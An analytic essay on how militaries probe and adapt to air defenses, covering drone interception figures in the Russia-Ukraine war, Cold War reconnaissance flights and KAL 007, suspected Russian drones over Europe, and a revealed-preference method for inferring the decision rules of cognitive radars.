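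Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes the fall in July mainly to faster drones, chiefly the new Geran-4, a jet-powered descendant of the Shahed that flies about three times as fast as the propeller version. Texty's *A war of drones* (2026) puts launches of jet-powered drones at around 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

Separate counts for jets and propeller drones are the nearest thing to a control group, because both types faced the same defense in the same month. According to Owl Insight's figures for November 2026, Ukraine downed 2,062 of 2,809 jets, or 73 percent, and 89 percent of the other drones, a gap of 16 percentage points. According to Texty's and Welsch's figures, the jets' share of launches rose from 6 percent in June to 31 percent in July. With a 16-point gap, that 25-point rise would lower the overall interception rate by about 4 points, compared with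 an actual fall of 3.3 points.

The new mix could therefore account for the whole decline, even if Russia flew its older drones no better than before. The estimate is rough, partly because it applies November's gap to July. Welsch also called the use of jets sporadic before August, so Texty's count for July may be too high. Russia did not assign the two types at random, either. In early August it used jets almost exclusively against the Odesa region, where defenses may be stronger or weaker than average.

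Texty calls the jets Russia's response to Ukrainian interceptor drones. The dates suggest that this kind of learning was slower than a planner adjusting from raid to raid. People first saw the Geran-4 in the summer of 2025, and HUR says serial production began in January 2026, months before Ukraine's interception rate reached 91.5 percent in May. Ukraine had already proved its interceptors in combat in 2025. A Russian engineer who knew the interceptors were catching propeller drones could have decided to build a faster drone without knowing where any air defense battery was.

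The jets' advantage soon began to shrink. According to figures from Ukraine's General Staff in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine stopped 66 percent of them in October and 77 percent in the week of 22 to 28 November. The figures for ordinary drones barely changed, at 89 and 91 percent. By late October, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) was also reporting progress against the jets.

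### Counts that do not agree

All these trends depend on how Ukraine and outside analysts count results. Ukraine reported that in the raid of 6 to 7 May 2025 it shot down 81 of 187 drones, and that another 64 were decoys that disappeared from radar without causing damage. Counting both groups as stopped gives a success rate of 78 percent. Excluding the 64 decoys from both the drones stopped and the total, since they may have crashed or run out of fuel, gives 66 percent. Counting decoys that fall by themselves as stopped can thus make the defense look better in raids with more decoys.

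Jamming adds to the uncertainty. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* cites an Institute for the Study of War finding that, over two months, Ukraine listed almost half the Russian drones as lost to electronic warfare. A drone that vanishes from radar might have lost its way, landed in a field or flown too low to track.

Counts of Russian drones launched and stopped in October 2026 differ widely. The General Staff reported 6,473 strike drones launched and 4,859 stopped, or 75 percent. An analysis in *Росія розширила список засобів терору для ударів по Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, gave 6,076 launched and 5,294 stopped, or 87 percent. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), the categories that cover Shaheds, jets and decoys add up to 7,143 interceptions,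 more than the number of launches in either of the other sources. The ministry's total includes decoys and the General Staff's apparently does not, which may explain part of the difference.

The first two rates differ by 12 points, as much as the whole improvement from October 2025 to May 2026. A reader can compare months within one series, but a difference between two series may reflect only their counting methods. Russian planners have better launch figures, but they must judge the results from the same Ukrainian announcements, plus whatever their drones transmit.

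Hit rates are no easier to compare. The Associated Press found that less than 6 percent of drones hit a discernible target between late July and early November 2024. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, by the American policy institute CSIS, put the Shahed hit rate at 15 to 20 percent a year later. CSIS counted Shaheds, while the Associated Press's total included the many decoys that had no warhead and perhaps no target, so the roughly threefold difference doesn't necessarily mean that Russian drones became three times as effective.

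### Ukraine's decoys over Russia

Two Ukrainian military sources confirmed to Euromaidan Press in October 2025 that Ukraine also sends decoys (*Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*). They said that decoys draw Russian fire and let armed drones fly past while the crews reload, and one added that decoys also make Russia waste single-use interceptor drones. Neither described using decoys to study Russian defenses for a later attack.

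The article followed a post by the Russian Telegram channel Two Majors, which showed a plywood and plastic drone that it said had come down in Crimea. The channel accused Ukraine of copying the Gerbera. The Ukrainian sources would not say whether the drone was theirs.

Dagens, a news site that cites another outlet's summary of a CNN broadcast, quotes a Ukrainian commander with the call sign Vector as saying that Ukraine had sent hundreds of decoys, some empty and some armed. It adds that Ukraine has jet-powered decoys that look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar, and its planners hope Russian crews will repeatedly switch on their radars and reveal where they are. This is much closer to probing, but the account is third-hand, and the remark about radars is not among the commander's quoted words.

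Russian commentators say Ukraine does probe. On 21 October 2026, *Налёт «пустышками»?* (2026), published by Life.ru, a news site that receives Russian state funding, reported a theory from the Telegram channel Archangel of Spetsnaz. The channel saw no clear pattern in the latest strikes and concluded that Ukraine was most likely looking for air defense positions and convenient corridors. The drones followed familiar routes through the border regions, and some reached the Novgorod region.

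The channel inferred a purpose from a lack of obvious targets, which is weak evidence. A raid also looks aimless if the defense stops most of the drones, or if censors suppress news of what the drones hit. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have shot down 373 drones that night, after 149 and 136 on the two previous nights. A force that wanted only to test reactions could have sent far fewer. Perhaps the smaller raids were tests and the larger one used the results, but the nightly totals would look the same if Ukraine had just had more drones ready.

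Four days later, residents of Lipetsk found wreckage from an unidentified type of drone. Militarnyi's *Unknown Drones Used in Attack on Russia's Lipetsk* (2026) suggested, based on its size, that it might have been a decoy to overload the defenses or a scout to find them.

The interception rate over Russia can't be calculated from public figures, because Ukraine doesn't publish how many drones it launches. The Russian ministry claimed 15,848 shot down in November 2026, 17 percent fewer than in October. Owl Insight thinks these figures are heavily manipulated, since photographs and videos still show drones hitting their targets. A fall in claimed interceptions could mean that Ukraine launched fewer drones, that more got through, or that the ministry changed its reporting.

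### Patriot and the missiles' flight paths

Russia also changed how its ballistic missiles fly. When a missile follows a regular curve, the defender's computer can predict its position several seconds ahead and send an interceptor there. If the missile turns or dives late in its flight, the interceptor has very little time to correct its course. Welsch writes that Russia modified the paths of its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to make such corrections harder for the American-built Patriot, and that analysts long blamed these changes for Ukraine's low interception rates. Russia later made the final approach much steeper, which he says made interception harder still.

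The rate was only about 15 percent in October 2025, according to an expert assessment reported by Daily Sabah (2025), citing the news agency dpa. Welsch's monitor gives 17 percent for April 2026, 26 percent for May and 28 percent for July. The rate rose between October and May, after the first changes in the flight paths, so either Ukraine adapted or something else also affected the results.

The number of available interceptors is an obvious candidate. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A crew that fires two at every missile stops 75 percent of them. If supplies run low and it fires only one, it stops 50 percent, although neither the missile nor the Patriot has changed. In general, if each interceptor hits with probability $q$ and the crew fires $k$ of them, the share stopped is

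$$1-(1-q)^k$$

assuming that the shots succeed or fail independently. A better flight path lowers $q$ and a shortage lowers $k$, but the published interception rate combines them. A missile that nobody fired at and one that dodged two interceptors both count as missiles that got through.

Ukraine had a severe shortage of PAC-3 missiles, the Patriot's main interceptor against ballistic missiles. Ihnat said the constant shortage made interceptions harder, and that the number used in Iran could have supplied Ukraine for several years. Ukraine also stopped receiving American warnings of ballistic launches in October 2026, according to *Arms Trends in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). With less warning, a crew may have time to fire only one interceptor, or none.

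Russia also attacked in greater numbers, launching 123 ballistic missiles in July 2026, compared with a monthly average of 78 that year. HUR says that Russia had shifted production toward ballistic and cruise missiles since the spring to exploit the interceptor shortage. If so, Russian planners knew about the shortage, but they could have learned of it from news reports.

The changed flight paths are better evidence of adaptation than the interception rates. Russian engineers modified two missiles in a way that exploited a specific difficulty for Patriot, then modified them again. They may have drawn on earlier engagements, for example by checking which flight paths had gotten missiles through. They could also have worked from the general physics of interception, which every missile designer knows. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need records of individual engagements,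 including how many interceptors the crew fired and by how much they missed.

### Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan

The same records would help explain the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. According to press reports, a growing share of Iran's missiles got through as the war went on. Iran could have learned from its early salvos which times, launch areas or missile types worked best. But the share would also rise if Israel began to run short of interceptors and saved them for the most important targets, or if Iran fired older missiles first and kept newer ones for later. All of this could have happened within days in such a short war, and the share of missiles that got through is not enough to tell these causes apart.

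India said that Pakistan's drone waves of May 2025 may have been meant to test its air defenses. This is plausible because many drones arrived at many places, and Indian crews had good reason to worry about what their radars had revealed. But it is the defender's guess about the attacker's intentions, and drones sent to exhaust the guns or hit targets would have produced many of the same reactions. Evidence that Pakistan learned from the waves would have to come from a later attack that avoided the radars or used gaps the first waves had exposed.

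## Probing in peacetime and how it can be misread

In early August 1939, a month before the Second World War, a German airship flew up the east coast of Britain to find out what the new 350-foot masts there were for. General Wolfgang Martini, who headed the German air force's signals service, suspected they belonged to a radar network. According to NSA's *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, he wanted an airship because an airplane could not stay in one place long enough to record a series of signals.

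The airship could cruise 15 miles offshore in August only because it was peacetime. In a war, British fighters would soon have destroyed something so large and slow. Engineers also have years in peacetime to turn a recording into a jammer. A planner can learn where the radars are, what signals they use, how quickly fighters take off and how close an intruder may come before anyone challenges it. His findings about the crews' behavior are less reliable, because their orders may change when war begins. The defender can also keep some radar settings, known as wartime reserve modes, unused until then.

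### Martini's airship

Operators at Chain Home, the British radar network, tracked the airship along the coast. Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* describes an echo moving at only 60 miles an hour, so large that it first suggested 50 to 100 aircraft. The Germans aboard heard what they took for interference and reported no sign of a working radar system.

Accounts differ on why they failed. According to a history published by Pen & Sword, Martini listened on the wrong wavelengths and concluded that the stations weren't operating. Chain Home used a wavelength of about 12 meters and Germany's own Freya radar about 2.4 meters, so technicians who expected British radar to resemble Freya would have searched the wrong band. One engineer on the flight later blamed Martini, saying his radio tests had drowned out the receivers on the relevant wavelengths.

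According to Pen & Sword, the British kept their aircraft on the ground so that the airship's crew would not realize it had been spotted. Newspapers reported that two aircraft did take off from Dyce, near Aberdeen, but this did not prove that Britain had radar, because people on shore could see the airship.

The NSA article dates the first flight to May and names the airship as LZ 127, which had already been retired. Bournemouth University names its successor, LZ 130, which first flew along the British coast in July, according to its flight log. Martini got his answer only after Germany occupied the French coast in 1940 and could listen from the ground there.

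### Ferret flights and their losses

During the Cold War, the United States flew similar missions around the Soviet Union with aircraft that airmen called ferrets. Many crews only listened from outside the border, but some flew toward or across it to make the Soviets switch on radars and send up fighters. Project Palladium could provoke the same reactions with false radar targets, without sending a pilot.

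NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice* has the best official count of the losses. It documents 30 Soviet attacks on American reconnaissance aircraft, 13 of which succeeded. The first, over the Sea of Japan in October 1949, was on a B-29, which escaped. The Americans lost more than 40 reconnaissance aircraft to hostile fire in the European and Pacific areas between 1945 and 1977, a total that presumably includes attacks by other countries, such as North Korea.

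The agency counts 64 cryptologists, specialists in intercepted signals, who died in aerial reconnaissance, but gives no total that includes the pilots and other airmen who died with them. North Korean fighters shot down a Navy EC-121 in April 1969, killing 31 men, nine of them Navy cryptologists, according to Station HYPO, a website on naval cryptology. NSA's *A Dangerous Business* commemorates 90 Navy men, some of whom died in accidents or bad weather. The Cold War Museum puts the number lost to hostile fire in the hundreds, which is plausible for 40 aircraft but is not an official figure.

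A crew could also provoke the defenses by accident. On 2 September 1958, a C-130 that should have stayed 100 miles from the Soviet border strayed into Armenia, where MiG-17s shot it down and killed all 17 aboard. Soviet navigation beacons, which used frequencies close to those of Turkish beacons, may have misled the crew. Soviet officials claimed that the plane "fell." Eisenhower then released a recording of the fighter pilots talking during the attack, which contradicted the claim but also revealed to Moscow that the Americans could hear its pilots.

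### Drones over Europe

Edwards, Fox O’Loughlin and Bearn (2026), in *Russia’s UAV Campaign Over Europe*, compare the ferret flights with a wave of drone sightings over European states. Their report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, covers August 2024 to February 2026. They think Russia was using what its army calls reconnaissance by battle, in which a unit attacks mainly to make the defenders open fire and commit their reserves.

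One count, compiled from news reports and a conflict database, includes 144 drone sightings in 12 NATO countries and Ireland. It leaves out those judged to be hobbyists or spillover from the war in Ukraine. Germany had 58 sightings, Belgium 25 and Denmark 16. About 48 percent were over military sites. The monthly average rose from four before September 2025 to 22.5 between September and December.

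Edwards and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign and "likely" that Russian-linked ships, including tankers used to evade oil sanctions, launched or recovered some of the drones. They do not claim that every sighting was of a Russian drone, or of a drone at all.

Two cases are stronger than the rest. In January 2025, Danish police confirmed that up to 20 large drones had flown in formation over Køge, a port from which Denmark had shipped troops to NATO's eastern flank. In February 2026, the Swedish military concluded that a drone jammed near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle had come from a Russian spy ship, an exception to the report's statement that no European government had publicly attributed a sighting to Russia.

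The case against the tankers is weaker. French commandos boarded the Boracay, a tanker that had been off Denmark during drone sightings there in September 2025, and found two Russian employees of a private military company. Their presence suggests that someone in Russia was supervising the ship but does not show that the ship launched drones. European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026) notes that searches of a suspect ship found no evidence.

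Russia's embassy in Copenhagen called the Danish incidents a staged provocation. Edwards and colleagues describe Russian-aligned networks that blamed Ukraine or accused European governments of inventing a crisis. Independent investigators also have doubts. The Dutch outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. In June 2026, Denmark's Defence Command concluded that its own forces' observations ranged from confirmed drones to probable commercial aircraft. The command had no reliable baseline of normal drone activity to compare them with.

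Edwards and colleagues reply that European radars could not reliably track small, low-flying drones, so most real incursions would also have gone unconfirmed. This is a fair defense of their theory but not evidence for it. If real drones and false alarms would both usually go unconfirmed, the lack of confirmation favors neither explanation. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that many false reports would suit a Russian plan to create ambiguity, which makes the theory harder to disprove.

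The timing is ambiguous as well. The surge began in the month when Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours, and people who have just read about mysterious drones are more likely to report lights in the sky. European Pravda notes that reported incidents have since declined, which could mean either that a campaign ended or that public interest faded. Russia very probably flew some of these drones, but the evidence for a campaign of close to 144 flights is much weaker.

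### The night of 9 September 2025

Russian drones entered Poland during a raid on Ukraine on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. Edwards and colleagues report up to 24, while the Institute for the Study of War, cited in Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025), counted at least 19. Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s and an Italian early-warning aircraft responded.

The dispute is over whether Russia meant to send the drones into Poland. Its defense ministry said it had not planned to strike anything there, and Belarus, its ally, said that jamming had thrown drones off course. Jamming can do this. The Independent's *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones as Russia’s jamming tech throws them off* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that hit a power plant chimney in Estonia and empty fuel tanks in Latvia. Even nineteen drones straying in one night could have been an accident, because a jammer can deflect a whole group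 at once.

Edwards and colleagues point to several Gerbera decoys that flew toward Rzeszów-Jasionka Airport, a hub for military aid to Ukraine. The recovered drones reportedly carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards, which would let them use mobile networks in those countries. This suggests that someone had prepared for flights over NATO territory, although a Polish card can also roam on Ukrainian networks. The flight paths and the cards make a deliberate probe more likely than an accident, but they do not rule one out.

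Russia could have learned from the response in either case. An early-warning aircraft at 10,000 meters is in the line of sight of ground receivers up to about 400 kilometers away. Listeners in Belarus or Kaliningrad, the Russian territory north of Poland, could have recorded its radar signal and timed the allies' reaction, from the drones' border crossings to the fighter pilots' first radio calls. The pilots' choice of targets would have hinted at their rules of engagement, which govern when a crew may fire.

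The data Russia recorded is not public. One night provides only one measurement of reaction time, and the raid on Ukraine had probably already put Polish forces on alert. The allies announced some of the most useful details themselves, including which aircraft had taken off.

Over western Europe, the lack of a response may have been more informative. European Pravda reports that nobody shot down or intercepted any of the drones in the IISS study. A Russian planner who knew where his drones had flown could learn which places had no working defense, or where police and soldiers disagreed about who was allowed to act. He could learn similar things from stray Ukrainian drones without sending any of his own.

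### Choosing a response without knowing the intent

A defender has to respond before knowing why an intruder has come. If he turns on every radar and launches every fighter, the other side can record how he would fight, but if he holds back, a real attack may hit him.

Suppose that holding back during an attack costs $L$, and that responding fully to a probe costs $C$. The second cost includes the signals revealed and the risk of shooting down something harmless. If the probability of an attack is $p$, a full response is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

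$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If an unanswered attack would do 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the defender should respond fully whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2 percent. An attacker can therefore get a full reaction from a cautious defender by looking only slightly dangerous. Repeated harmless approaches lower the defender's estimate of the chance of an attack, as Israel's exercises did for Syria before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. In a crisis the estimate rises, and crews may fire a missile in response to the kind of approach they ignored a month earlier.

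Errors are especially likely when different kinds of flight look alike. Olga Oliker and Alexander Graef warn in Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* that officials can mistake routine flights for deliberate signals, signals for escalation, and civilian drones for hostile ones. They recommend keeping military communication channels open so each side can ask the other what it is doing.

### American flights near Soviet borders

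In the early 1980s, American ships and aircraft carried out secret operations close to the Soviet Union, partly to unsettle its leaders. William Schneider, a State Department official who saw reports on the flights, later recalled squadrons that flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, after radars had switched on and units had gone on alert. Whatever their main purpose, the feints would have given American eavesdroppers many signals to record.

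Soviet leaders were already afraid of a surprise attack. In 1981, they ordered a worldwide intelligence effort, Operation RYAN, to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph published by the CIA's history center but presenting his own views, Fischer (1997) concludes that the fear was largely genuine. He suggests that RYAN may have been a response to the first of the American operations, but he also cites memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and the KGB's belief that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Business Insider's *A Declassified CIA Paper Shows How Close The US And The Soviets* quotes him as calling the American campaign "practically invisible," even to the CIA, so historians have little evidence for matching particular flights to Soviet reactions.

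A better-documented incident occurred in April 1983, when U.S. Navy aircraft flew over part of the Kuril Islands, which the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed. The State Department rejected the Soviet protest, but in internal deliberations published by the National Security Archive (2018), it acknowledged that a Navy plane "probably did pass over" the territory during simulated bombing runs. The Soviet chargé d'affaires warned that the United States would be responsible for the consequences.

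Brian Morra, then an Air Force intelligence officer in Japan, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Soviets fired air defense officers for failing to respond. Units across the Soviet Far East stayed on hair-trigger alert all summer. An officer who let an intruder pass now risked his career, which gave him a stronger reason not to hold back even if an attack was no more likely. In July, American intelligence officers in Japan warned that any aircraft, even a civilian airliner, was in grave danger if the Soviets took it for a border violator.

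### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula because of a navigational error. It had passed through an area where an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been waiting for a Soviet missile test, and Soviet commanders could not identify the airliner. A Su-15 fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island as it was about to leave Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

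Soviet spokesmen said that the airliner had been spying and that its pilots had ties to American intelligence. In a memorandum, the CIA (1983) denied any association. Soviet officers had some reason to take the idea of a spying airliner seriously, since in November 1981 a Soviet airliner had reportedly switched off its transponder and descended to fly over RAF Boulmer, a British radar base. Two days after the shootdown, Morra writes, Soviet commanders wrongly decided that a Navy EP-3 had crossed the border and ordered two MiG-23s to destroy it. The EP-3 escaped, and an American general called off the F-15s he had sent to intercept the MiGs.

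According to Morra, American intelligence agencies eventually attributed the loss of Flight 007 to months of hair-trigger alerts, fear of punishment and confusion about the aircraft's identity. That would make the April overflights an indirect cause, since they had led to the alerts and dismissals. But Morra took part in these events and has written a novel about them, and he cites no Soviet commander who said he was thinking of the Kurils that night. Fischer is more cautious. His summary links the war scare to Moscow's response to American condemnation after the shootdown, but does not say the scare caused the shootdown.

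Soviet pilots had also fired on stray aircraft in calmer years. They shot down the C-130 over Armenia in 1958, and in April 1978 they hit another Korean airliner that had wandered off course near Murmansk, killing two passengers. The flights of the early 1980s cannot explain either attack. Those flights probably made Soviet officers less willing to let an unidentified aircraft go in 1983, but the evidence does not show that Flight 007 would have survived without them.

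## Inferring the rules of a radar that adapts

Peacetime recordings of a radar stay useful only while the radar reacts to the same situation in the same way. Fan Song crews could change their routine, but their equipment gave them few options, and a listener could record most of them. A cognitive radar automatically adjusts its waveform, beam and timing to what it senses, and can do so many times in one engagement. If it could combine 10 waveforms, 10 pulse rates and 10 lengths of time to spend on a target, an observer could record all 1,000 combinations and still not know which one it would use when a drone turned toward it.

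To predict that, he has to learn the rule the radar uses to choose. The radar's output is not enough by itself, because outside events drive its behavior, as Feng, Jiang and Tang argue in *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024). A probe helps because the observer controls the outside event. He can record each maneuver of his drone next to the signal that followed, then look for a rule that explains all the pairs.

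### Maneuvers as prices

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an enemy radar with a method economists use to study shoppers. Economists cannot see a shopper's tastes, so they record prices and purchases and check whether any consistent set of tastes would explain them. In the paper, the drone's maneuvers replace the prices, and the radar's choices replace the purchases.

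The drone flies in rounds, with one pattern of acceleration in each. The probe vector $\alpha$ lists how strongly it maneuvers in each component of its motion. The radar tracks it with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts where a target will be and corrects the prediction after every measurement. It also settles on a waveform for the round, and the response vector $\beta$ lists how precisely that waveform measures each component. Precision has a cost, because it makes the radar easier to detect or leaves less capacity for other targets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore give the radar a limited budget:

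$$\alpha\cdot\beta = \alpha(1)\beta(1) + \alpha(2)\beta(2) + \dots \le 1$$

They then ask whether a single utility function $U$, which gives every possible response a score, explains what the radar did in every round $k$:

$$\beta_k \in \arg\max_{\alpha_k\cdot\beta\,\le\,1} U(\beta)$$

Each response must have the highest score of any the radar's resources allowed at the time. The only other condition is that more precision always raises the score. The radar's software doesn't have to contain a scoring function, as long as the radar behaves as if it did.

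Another version uses several drones. Here $\beta$ is the share of time the radar spends on each drone, which the drone measures with an onboard receiver. The price $\alpha$ is how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's position. When the radar tracks a drone poorly, $\alpha$ is low, which gives the radar a reason to look at that drone for longer.

### Afriat's theorem

If the radar chooses one response when another was also within its resource limit, the chosen response must score at least as high as the other. If the other would have used fewer resources, the chosen response must score strictly higher, because the radar could have used the difference to make the other response slightly more precise.

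The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how much such comparisons can establish. According to his theorem, some utility function explains a finite set of probes and responses if, and only if, the comparisons never run in a contradictory circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This is equivalent to finding a number $\phi_k$ and a positive number $\lambda_k$ for every round, such that for every pair of rounds $k$ and $s$

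$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s - \beta_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the score of the response in round $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more budget in that round. The term $\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)$ is the extra budget that response $s$ would have needed in round $k$. Response $s$ can score higher than the chosen response only if it would have needed more budget, and the inequality limits how much higher. If it would have needed less, it must score lower.

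The observer doesn't need a theory of what the radar optimizes. For 50 rounds, he has to find 100 numbers that satisfy about 2,500 linear inequalities, which an ordinary computer can do almost at once.

### Two probes worked through

Suppose the radar responds to the probe $\alpha_1 = (1,2)$ with $\beta_1 = (0.8, 0.1)$ and to $\alpha_2 = (2,1)$ with $\beta_2 = (0.1, 0.8)$. Each response uses the whole budget of 1, since $0.8 + 2\times0.1 = 1$ and $2\times0.1 + 0.8 = 1$. At the first probe, the second response would have used $0.1 + 2\times0.8 = 1.7$, which is over the budget. By symmetry, the first response would also have used 1.7 at the second probe. Neither response was within budget when the radar chose the other, so the choices do not contradict each other. Setting $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ satisfies both inequalities, because each reduces to $0 \le 0.7$.

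Now suppose the radar answers with $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$. These also cost exactly 1 when the radar chooses them. But at the first probe the second response would have cost $0.4 + 2\times0.2 = 0.8$, and at the second probe the first would have cost 0.8 as well. The radar chose each response when the other was cheaper, so each would have to score higher than the other. Afriat's inequalities become

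$$\phi_2 - \phi_1 \le -0.2\,\lambda_1, \qquad \phi_1 - \phi_2 \le -0.2\,\lambda_2$$

Adding them gives $0 \le -0.2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. No utility function can explain this radar.

Two probes are a weak test, however. A radar that picked a random point on each budget line would contradict itself only if each point fell in the third of its line that the other budget also covers. That happens one time in nine, so the random radar would pass 89 percent of the time. The drone also has to maneuver hard in one component and gently in another, then reverse the two on the second flight. If the second flight is gentler in every component, every response the radar could make before is still within its budget, and no pair of responses that uses the full budget can be contradictory.

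### From a set of utilities to a prediction

When the data pass, the observer can build a utility function from the numbers he found:

$$U(\beta) = \min_k\,\{\phi_k + \lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta-\beta_k)\}$$

But many other numbers usually satisfy the inequalities. In the consistent example, $\phi_2$ could be 0.5 higher or 0.5 lower than $\phi_1$, so the data do not show which response the radar would choose if both were available. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order would also fit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a monograph on inferring goals from behavior, Krishnamurthy therefore considers a single best estimate of little use and works with the whole set of solutions.

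The observer can still use the set to predict the response to a new probe, by keeping only the responses that would not contradict the earlier ones. Suppose the next probe is $(0.75, 3)$ and the radar's response will be $(x, y)$, with $0.75x + 3y = 1$. The old response $(0.8, 0.1)$ would use only 0.9 of the budget of 1, so the radar must rank its new response above that one. It chose $(0.8, 0.1)$ at the first probe, so the new response must have been over budget then, which means $x + 2y > 1$. Combined with $0.75x + 3y = 1$, this gives $y < 1/6$. The budget alone would have allowed any $y$ up to $1/3$, so the earlier observations have halved the range.

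With a different probe, an observer might learn almost nothing. At $(1,1)$, the same two observations rule out only the two ends of the budget line. To predict how the radar will treat a particular approach, the observer needs earlier probes relevant to that approach.

### Telling noise from inconsistency

In their simplest simulations, Krishnamurthy and colleagues assumed perfect measurements. They drew 50 probes, each with two components chosen at random between 0.1 and 1.1. One simulated radar maximized the product of its two precisions, and others maximized the sum or a weighted product. All of these radars passed the test, while a radar that responded at random failed with high probability. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a radar maximizing a utility will pass, so these results check the method but provide no new information about radars.

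A real observer measures the response with some error, $\bar\beta_k = \beta_k + \epsilon_k$, and a small error can create a contradiction where none exists. The test therefore allows some slack. It looks for the smallest $T \ge 0$ for which numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ satisfy

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\,[\alpha_k\cdot(\bar\beta_s - \bar\beta_k) + T]$$

The observer then simulates his measurement errors many times and records the largest distortion they cause in each simulation:

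$$M = \max_{k \ne s}\;\alpha_k\cdot(\epsilon_k - \epsilon_s)$$

If the errors produce an $M$ larger than $T$ in more than, say, 5 percent of simulations, they could account for the contradictions, and he classifies the radar as cognitive. Otherwise, he rejects that explanation. With this threshold, he will wrongly reject a cognitive radar at most 5 percent of the time, provided he knows how his errors are distributed.

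The test has no such guarantee against the opposite mistake, calling a radar cognitive when it is not. It classes a radar as cognitive unless the evidence against that is strong enough, and noisier measurements weaken the evidence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a radar that divided its time among three targets over 20 rounds, with random probes between 0 and 0.05. When the measurement noise was low, the test easily separated a cognitive radar from one that divided its time at random. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the results for the two were almost identical. That is an error of about 30 percent, since the average share is a third when a radar splits all its time among three targets.

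### Choosing probes that separate the two

The observer can reduce these mistakes by choosing better probes. With three targets and 20 rounds, he has 60 numbers to set. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used an algorithm that shifts all 60 at once, each up or down at random, then tries the opposite shifts and compares the two error rates. It then moves the probes in the direction that gave the lower rate. Each step takes two estimates of the error rate, while testing the numbers one at a time would take 120.

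The experiment ran for 200 steps with 100 trials for each estimate, keeping the noise at 0.1 and the limit on wrongly rejecting a cognitive radar at 5 percent. The rate at which the test wrongly classified a non-cognitive radar as cognitive fell from 1 to about 0.2. Random probes had been useless at this noise level, so the gain came entirely from choosing the drones' maneuvers.

The chance that a radar that passes the test is cognitive depends on how common cognitive radars are. If half of the radars an observer meets are cognitive, the chance is about 83 percent. If only one in ten is, it falls to 35 percent.

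Running this procedure against an enemy would be much harder. The observer would need 8,000 responses (two sets of 20 probes at each of 200 steps), even if he simulated the noise in each trial. Collecting them at one a minute would take more than five days of continuous flying. He would also need responses from a radar that he knows is not cognitive, because the algorithm is meant to reduce the rate at which such radars pass. In practice he would have to choose the probes beforehand, on a simulated radar, and hope that the real one resembled it.

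That may be a poor assumption, because the non-cognitive radar in this simulation changed its preferences at random in every round, while most radars that do not adapt follow a fixed schedule. A radar might spend a third of its time on each target whatever the drones do. Its responses would all be the same, so every cost difference would be zero and equal values of $\phi$ would satisfy all the inequalities. The radar would pass the test unless the observer also checked that it used its full budget each time. He would notice that the response never changed, but he could miss a less obvious fixed rule. If an engineer programmed a radar to spend half its budget on each of two components, its responses would be exactly those of a radar that maximized the product of its two precisions. The difference may not matter to an attacker who only wants to predict the next response.

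### Where a real radar may break the assumptions

The method assumes that the radar's utility stays the same across all probes. Some utility can explain any single response, so a change in utility between probes could explain even the inconsistent pair $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$. An operator could have switched the radar from searching to tracking, or a software update could have altered its settings. An observer who assumed a constant utility might then wrongly conclude that the radar followed no rule.

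Feng and colleagues object that one utility cannot explain the behavior of a radar that performs several tasks. Their method sorts stretches of recorded behavior into groups, fits a separate utility to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups and utilities are consistent with each other. In simulations, it did better than the methods they compared it with. But adding utilities makes any behavior easier to explain, and an observer who used a separate one for every response could explain all the data without being able to predict what the radar would do next.

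*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a target that keeps revising its estimate of the radar's goal while the radar chases it. The experimenters tested the estimate by having a simulated radar pursue the estimated goal instead of its real one and measuring how much information it gathered about the target. Constant revision might help an observer follow a change in the radar's priorities, but he would still need enough responses after the change to notice it.

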